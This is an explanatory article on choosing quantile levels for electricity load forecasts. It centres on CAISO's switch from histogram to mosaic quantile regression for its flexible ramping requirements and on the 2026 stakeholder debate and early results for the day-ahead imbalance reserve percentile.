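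A conventional confidence level makes forecasts comparable between years and organisations, and nobody can adjust it to get a convenient answer. It also implies a ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost, which the organisation can check. The 0.9 quantile is right if a shortage costs 9 times as much per megawatt as a surplus. The ratio is 39 for the 0.975 quantile and 199 for the 0.995 quantile. If nobody in the organisation would defend the implied ratio, the level should change.

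Choosing the confidence level by cost is better when errors have mainly financial consequences, as for a supplier who can always buy missing power at a known price. It works less well when a small shortage requires an expensive purchase but a large one causes a blackout, because the cost per megawatt then depends on the size of the shortage. The operator would have to calculate the expected cost from the whole distribution, including the part of the tail that is hardest to estimate.

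A reliability standard states how often the system may fail. Hong and Lee cite a North American planning criterion of 0.1 loss-of-load events a year, or one in ten years, as a reason for reporting the reserve that would cover 99.5 percent of hours. But load would exceed that reserve in about 44 hours a year, far more often than once in ten years. A standard also covers failures of power stations and allows for imports and emergency measures, so an operator needs to simulate the whole system to convert it into a quantile of load.

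For routine reserves, cost is probably the best basis for choosing the confidence level, because the level is usually moderate enough to test on held-out data. Long-term planning has to start from the reliability standard, even though the calculation then depends on a tail model that nobody can test properly. A conventional level makes the most sense for published forecasts, because their users have different costs.

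### When to publish several levels

One level is enough when a forecast is used for a single decision with stable costs, and it is easier to explain and test than several. But a single user may need more than one level if prices change, since the newsvendor level changes with them. A buyer might need the 0.4 quantile in one hour and the 0.7 quantile in the next.

Some users don't need a load quantile. *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets* (2022) considers a buyer who pays the same price for missing power as they would receive for surplus power. Each megawatt-hour bought in advance then replaces one at that price, whatever demand turns out to be, so the best purchase depends only on expected prices. The paper calls this case unrealistic. Scheduling a power station with start-up costs is more complex and requires weighing many possible outcomes together.

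A grid operator that publishes forecasts for suppliers, traders and network planners cannot know all their costs, so it should publish a range of levels, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, and let users interpolate. It should be able to test even the outermost levels. If a test needs at least ten expected exceedances, a year of daily peaks supports levels up to about 0.97. If the operator also publishes a 0.999 quantile, it should state which tail model it used and how much the estimate changes with the threshold.

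## Reserve sizing by California's grid operator

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses quantiles of net load errors to decide how much capacity to keep in reserve. In 2023 it replaced a simple way of estimating these quantiles with quantile regression, but its market monitor found little improvement. In 2026 it had to choose a quantile level for a new reserve that it buys a day ahead.

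### Errors between two forecasts

CAISO already forecasts net load, so it needs a range for the forecast's error. Its real-time market schedules power stations every 15 minutes and adjusts the schedules every five minutes. For the main reserve in this market, the error is the net load forecast in the final five-minute run minus an earlier forecast from the 15-minute run, so the calculation doesn't use metered load. If the 15-minute forecast for 18:00 to 18:15 is 30,000 MW and the three five-minute forecasts are 30,200, 30,650 and 30,400 MW, the errors are 200, 650 and 400 MW. The largest goes into the data for the upward requirement, and the smallest into the data for the downward one.

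The upward requirement is how much capacity must be able to increase output at short notice, and the downward requirement is how much must be able to reduce it. CAISO buys this capacity as the "flexible ramping product". The requirements are also part of a test in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, the real-time market that CAISO shares with other western grid operators. Before each hour, every participating area must show that it has enough capacity of its own.

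Until February 2023, CAISO sorted past forecast errors and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, the limits of a 95 percent interval. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, written for CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, calls this the histogram method. The errors came from the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays for a weekday, or the previous 20 weekend days for a weekend day.

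The histogram method sets the same requirement whatever the forecast for the hour in question. This can matter for solar power, according to *Flexible Ramping Product Refinements Initiative Appendix C* (Zhou, 2020), which sets out CAISO's case for a new method. Solar forecasts are least reliable in partly cloudy weather, when they are in the middle of their range, and their errors are smaller when they are close to zero or full output.

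### Mosaic quantile regression

The new method, "mosaic" quantile regression, makes the requirement depend on the current forecasts of load, wind and solar power. It uses the previous 180 days of data, with separate regressions for each area, each hour of the day, and weekdays and weekends. CAISO calculates the upward requirement as follows:

1. Fit a quantile of the load error as a quadratic function of the 15-minute load forecast X, aX² + bX + c. Do the same for wind and solar. The level is 0.975 for load but 0.025 for wind and solar, because net load rises when they produce less than forecast.
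2. Combine the three fitted values into one number, the mosaic variable M.
3. Fit the 0.975 quantile of the net load error as a quadratic function of M.
4. Calculate M from the current forecasts and insert it into the final equation.
5. Apply the caps.

If L, W, S and N stand for load, wind, solar and net load, and the subscripts H and Q for histogram and quantile regression, then

M = N_H − (L_H − W_H − S_H) + (L_Q − W_Q − S_Q)

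Suppose the histogram values are 700 MW for load, −500 MW for wind and −800 MW for solar. Together they would raise net load by 2,000 MW, but such large errors rarely coincide, so the histogram value for net load is only 1,500 MW. On a partly cloudy afternoon, the regressions give 700, −400 and −1,100 MW, which together would raise net load by 2,200 MW. M is then 1,500 − 2,000 + 2,200 = 1,700 MW. The final regression determines how much of the extra 200 MW goes into the requirement, based on how net load errors varied with M in the past.

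The upward requirement has three limits. It cannot exceed the level that only the top 1 percent of errors exceeded over the past 90 days, counting all hours of the day. A similar cap uses errors from the past 180 days, but only for the same hour of the day. The requirement also cannot fall below zero. The downward requirement has equivalent limits.

### The operator's simulation

Zhou tested both methods on 2019 data from six areas in the western market, giving each method the previous 40 days of data. The last column of the table shows the pinball loss, calculated from the published coverage, average distance from the requirement and average size of a miss.

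| Area | Coverage, histogram | Coverage, mosaic | Requirement, histogram | Requirement, mosaic | Change in pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO | 96.7% | 96.1% | 603 MW | 547 MW | −4% |
| Arizona Public Service | 96.9% | 96.2% | 123 MW | 117 MW | +1% |
| Idaho Power | 97.2% | 96.8% | 66 MW | 62 MW | −6% |
| NV Energy | 97.0% | 96.1% | 71 MW | 62 MW | −1% |
| PacifiCorp East | 97.0% | 96.6% | 109 MW | 107 MW | 0% |
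| PacifiCorp West | 97.2% | 96.9% | 59 MW | 54 MW | −11% |

The mosaic method lowered the average requirement in every area, by 2 to 12 percent. Coverage also fell in every area and moved further from the 97.5 percent target, so some of the reduction came from accepting more misses. The pinball loss still improved clearly in three areas and hardly changed in the others, which is a real but modest gain. Zhou also reports testing two simpler quantile regressions, one on the net load forecast alone and one on the three component forecasts together, and choosing the mosaic version because it performed better.

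### The market monitor's review

Jeong compared the methods on the market's data from February to September 2023. The results cover the combined group of areas that had passed the capacity test. The mosaic figures include the caps.

| Requirement | Coverage, mosaic | Coverage, histogram | Average requirement, mosaic | Average requirement, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute, upward | 96% | 97% | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW |
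| 15-minute, downward | 96% | 97% | 1,243 MW | 1,363 MW |
| 5-minute, upward | 97% | 97% | 258 MW | 267 MW |
| 5-minute, downward | 97% | 97% | 275 MW | 286 MW |

Jeong compares these figures with a goal of 95 percent, but that goal applies to the whole interval. Each limit on its own should cover 97.5 percent. The 15-minute mosaic interval has 4 percent of errors beyond each limit, so it covers about 92 percent. The histogram interval covers about 94 percent.

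The mosaic method needed 143 MW (9 percent) less upward capacity on average than the histogram method. When its requirement fell short, the average shortfall was 320 MW, compared with 310 MW for the histogram. These figures imply a pinball loss of about 45 MW for both methods, and the published coverage is rounded too coarsely to tell which is lower. The results therefore do not show the gain found in Zhou's simulation. Between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m., the saving in the 15-minute upward requirement shrank to 36 MW. In Jeong's table, the five-minute requirements during those hours were higher with the mosaic method, although Jeong describes them as lower in the text.

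Jeong gave both methods in this comparison 180 days of data so that they would differ only in technique, whereas the histogram CAISO had abandoned used 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. The comparison is a fair test of regression as a technique, but it doesn't show whether CAISO was better off than before February 2023.

Jeong attributes the similar scores to the mosaic variable being a poor predictor of the size of net load errors. Jeong replicated the regressions, estimated them many times on resampled data, and tested whether each coefficient differed from zero. In the upward regressions, only 35 percent of the coefficients did. The share was about 65 percent for solar but about 20 percent for the final regression on the mosaic variable. Solar did best around sunrise and sunset, probably because the forecast for a given hour changes with the length of the day.

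These percentages probably understate the relationship. Each equation contains a forecast and its square, which rise and fall together, so the two coefficients can be jointly significant even if neither is significant alone. A joint test would avoid this problem. The equal pinball losses are better evidence that the regression added little. Jeong also replaced the mosaic variable with random numbers and got nearly the same average requirement in most hours of the day, but this is weaker evidence because a good conditional forecast can have the same average as the histogram if it is higher on risky days and lower on safe ones.

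### Thirteen observations in the tail

The small sample may be the main reason for the poor result. In 180 days, a given hour has about 514 quarter-hours on weekdays and 205 on weekends. Only 2.5 percent of them, or 13 on weekdays and five on weekends, lie above the 0.975 quantile. The final regression has three coefficients, so its curve passes exactly through three observations and leaves only three to five weekend observations above it.

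Even these numbers overstate the amount of independent data. Jeong found a correlation of 0.78 between net load errors 15 minutes apart, falling to 0.4 at one hour and 0.08 at three hours. The 13 weekday observations may therefore come from only a few days. The histogram also has few extreme errors to draw on, but it estimates one number from them instead of three.

Without the caps, the mosaic outputs ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. For comparison, load on the whole western grid peaked at 168,500 MW in July 2026, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026). Only about 0.8 percent of outputs were beyond 10,000 MW in either direction, but they brought the average uncapped upward requirement between 8 p.m. and 9 p.m. down to −900 MW.

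The quadratic equations help explain these values. The mosaic variable contains the square of the load forecast, and the final regression squares the mosaic variable, so the output can grow with the fourth power of the load forecast. This does little harm within the range of past data, but summer load forecasts can be well above anything in the previous 180 days, and Jeong found that this produced extremely large outputs. CAISO adjusts past wind and solar forecasts for newly built capacity, but it had no similar adjustment for load. When the regression's output exceeds a cap, the cap sets the requirement instead.

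### The disputed specification error

Jeong also found two faults in the equations. One is that the histogram terms in the mosaic variable M have no effect. They are constant within each sample, so they shift M by a fixed amount, and the coefficients of the final regression adjust to cancel the shift. Jeong confirmed this by removing the terms for one day, which left every requirement unchanged.

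The other supposed fault is more doubtful. The component regressions use the 15-minute forecast, X, to explain the error Y − X, where Y is the five-minute forecast, so X appears on both sides of the equation. Jeong shows that the coefficient b is therefore 1 less than it would be in a regression of Y on X. The review calls this a specification error because b reflects the relation between the two forecasts rather than between the forecast and its error.

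But subtracting 1 is exactly what turns a quantile of Y into a quantile of the error. Once X is known,

Q(Y − X | X) = Q(Y | X) − X

If the upper quantile of the five-minute load forecast is 1.02X, the upper quantile of the error is 0.02X, or 600 MW when X is 30,000 MW. Both regressions give the same requirement, so this feature is unlikely to have harmed the forecasts. As a remedy, Jeong proposes using the 15-minute forecast from an interval or an hour earlier, which would replace current information with older information.

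### What the monitor recommended

Jeong recommended that CAISO consider going back to the histogram for the flexible ramping product and the capacity test while it developed something better. The histogram covers about as many errors and is much easier for market participants to predict. Predictability matters most for the capacity test, because an area cannot prepare for a requirement it doesn't know. For that test, Jeong suggested a simple formula based on each area's load, wind and solar power.

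Jeong wanted CAISO to use more than 180 days of data, with seasonal adjustments, if it kept the mosaic method. Other options were to pool several hours in one regression or to regress net load errors directly on the forecasts, without the mosaic step. Pooling looks the most promising because it addresses the shortage of extreme observations. Zhou had already rejected direct regressions, but Jeong notes that a later CAISO study used to choose the model calculated errors from the wrong interval, so the models needed to be compared again.

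Jeong also recommended a separate model for each use of net load uncertainty, because the errors differ so much. In CAISO's own area, the standard deviation of upward errors was 105 MW for the five-minute product, 509 MW for the 15-minute product, and 1,395 MW between the day-ahead and five-minute forecasts.

The review calls the day-ahead errors thin-tailed because their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is about 1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. This must be a misreading, because kurtosis can never be less than 1 plus the square of the skewness, which is 2 for the upward day-ahead errors. The table apparently gives kurtosis in excess of the normal distribution's 3, which would mean the day-ahead errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution.

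### A percentile for the day-ahead reserve

On 1 May 2026, CAISO opened its day-ahead market to other areas, starting with the two run by the utility PacifiCorp. That day it also introduced the imbalance reserve, which is capacity bought a day ahead to cover the difference between day-ahead and real-time net load. CAISO had planned to set the requirements at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of this difference. But *Day-ahead market enhancements configurable parameters* (Bautista Alderete, 2026), a briefing to CAISO's board two days before the launch, gives the 90th and 10th percentiles as the starting values, which CAISO could adjust later with experience.

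The two-sided interval shrank from 95 to 80 percent, which made net load four times as likely to exceed the upper limit. If the errors were normal with a mean of zero, the upward requirement would fall by 35 percent. Staff of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, put the actual reduction in reserve awards at 30 to 40 percent.

Their estimate appears in *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026), a collection of responses to CAISO's proposal. The CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, also estimated there the cost of three options for CAISO's own area. It read prices and quantities off charts of CAISO's test results for one day, 12 March 2026, and multiplied that day's cost by 365.

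| Percentiles | Two-sided interval | Chance of exceeding the upper limit | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5 and 2.5 | 95% | 2.5% | $160 million |
| 90 and 10 | 80% | 10% | $66 million |
| 75 and 25 | 50% | 25% | $17 million |

The ratios between the three estimates are more useful than their levels, because all three come from the same mild day in March. The office acknowledged that such a day is a poor guide to a whole year. It asked for the 75th and 25th percentiles, with daily adjustments within the first year.

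### The case for going lower

The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026) also argued for a percentile below the 90th. CAISO decides how much of the requirement to buy at a given price using a demand curve, which values each megawatt by the chance of needing it and the cost of not having it. The curve assumes that a shortage costs at least $247 per megawatt-hour because it would force CAISO to break its rules on emergency reserves. The monitor considers breaking those rules unlikely, since the real-time market has other ways to cover a shortfall.

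Under the cost rule, the value of the last megawatt depends on the assumed cost of a shortage. If a shortage costs $247, the last megawatt is worth about $6 at the 97.5th percentile, $25 at the 90th and $62 at the 75th. Sellers may not bid more than $55, so stopping at the 75th percentile would never make sense at that shortage cost. If a shortage costs $50, the last megawatt at the 90th percentile is worth only $5. The disagreement over percentiles is therefore largely about the cost of a shortage, which neither side had measured.

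The monitor also cited operators' past practice. After the day-ahead market closes, CAISO runs a "residual unit commitment" to make sure it has enough capacity to meet its own load forecast, and operators can add a margin for uncertainty. They had set this margin at the 75th percentile or lower on the vast majority of days. In 2024, according to the CPUC staff, they used the 97.5th percentile in 3 percent of hours, the 75th in 29 percent and the 50th in 20 percent, and added no margin in the other 48 percent.

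These figures are good evidence against buying reserves at the 97.5th percentile in every hour, but weaker evidence for a fixed 75th percentile, because the operators could choose a higher margin on days that looked risky. Daily adjustment, as the Public Advocates Office proposed, would be closer to what the operators did.

The CPUC staff also objected that customers might pay most of California's power stations twice for being available, because those stations already have contracts that oblige them to offer their output in the real-time market.

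### Concerns about going too low

PacifiCorp accepted the 90th percentile but opposed the 75th. Its areas have no equivalent of California's contracts, so generators there are obliged to offer capacity mainly by the day-ahead capacity test, which includes the imbalance reserve requirement. PacifiCorp also warned that at the 75th percentile the day-ahead requirement could fall below the real-time one. If operators then made up the difference by hand, the new reserve would fail at one of its main purposes, replacing such adjustments.

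The Energy Authority, which represents smaller utilities in these areas, had the opposite complaint, that the capacity test was too strict in trials. A utility short of capacity had to buy power from outside its area at a time of day when few sellers were available. Because conditions differ between areas, one percentile may not suit them all. The Department of Market Monitoring acknowledged this problem in a second set of comments on 30 April. It supported the 90th percentile for the launch, asked CAISO to be ready to lower it quickly, and suggested varying the percentile between areas and between the test and the market.

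The California Energy Storage Alliance raised other objections just before the launch, in *Comments on 4/16 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group Meeting* (2026). It thought the looser settings as a whole would award reserve to batteries without enough charge to deliver it, though it did not oppose the starting values. It would have preferred to limit costs through the demand curve.

Six Cities, a group of municipal utilities in southern California, pointed to a new operating procedure. As the group understood it, CAISO would use the residual unit commitment to raise capacity to the 97.5th percentile whenever it expected a peak load above 42,000 MW, which would in effect restore the original 95 percent interval on those days. San Diego Gas & Electric raised the same concern. Load passed the threshold in the first summer, reaching 43,625 MW on 15 July. A higher percentile on the hottest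 days is defensible, since a shortage then costs more, but under this rule the 90th percentile does not fully describe how much capacity CAISO secures.

### The first three months

Reserve costs were lower than many had feared. *Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2026) covers May to July 2026, when imbalance reserve prices were below $5 per megawatt-hour in most hours in all three areas. Payments came to $7.9 million for upward reserve and $2.7 million for downward reserve. At that rate, the total would be about $42 million over a full year.

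CAISO (2026) reported that prices in May averaged less than $1.50 in CAISO's area and PacifiCorp East, where the market bought the full requirement all month, and $7.50 in PacifiCorp West. Prices were lower and steadier in June. CAISO's 1 June market report mentions occasional spikes of up to $55 in PacifiCorp West.

Just before the launch, CPUC staff estimated that the imbalance reserve and a second new product, reliability capacity, would together cost $508 million a year. They based this on five days of tests in April, in which CAISO itself had reportedly entered more than half of the imbalance reserve bids because many companies were not taking part. The residual unit commitment, in which CAISO buys reliability capacity, cost $10.3 million a month from May to July, which put the two products together at about $165 million a year. Much of that is a new cost. The residual unit commitment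 had a similar cost on paper in the previous year, but CAISO paid only about 2 percent of it because most power stations had to offer this capacity for nothing.

CAISO's area accounted for about 70 percent of the total imbalance reserve requirement. Requirements were highest between 6 and 8 a.m. and between 5 and 7 p.m., when solar output rises or falls quickly. Hildebrandt does not report coverage, the share of hours in which net load stayed at or below the estimated percentile, which would test the percentile directly. If the 90th percentile was correct, net load should have exceeded it in about 221 of the 2,208 hours from May to July.

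In July, operators made manual adjustments in 139 hours, compared with 452 in July 2025, and the average adjustment fell from 835 to 125 MW. CAISO attributes part of the drop to the new reserve. The drop suggests that operators trusted the reserve, but it doesn't show that they needed all of it, because they may have stopped adding a margin once CAISO had already bought one through the market.

Six Cities raised this point in August, citing CAISO's statement in a presentation that the market had used the reserve very little. Low use does not prove that the requirement is too high, because if errors were normal with a mean of zero, the market would use on average only 27 percent of even a correct 90th percentile requirement. Use consistently far below that would be a reason to lower the percentile. CAISO replied in *ISO's Responses to Stakeholder Comments for June's report* (2026), dated 24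 August, that it was still evaluating how much reserve to buy and how often the market used it.
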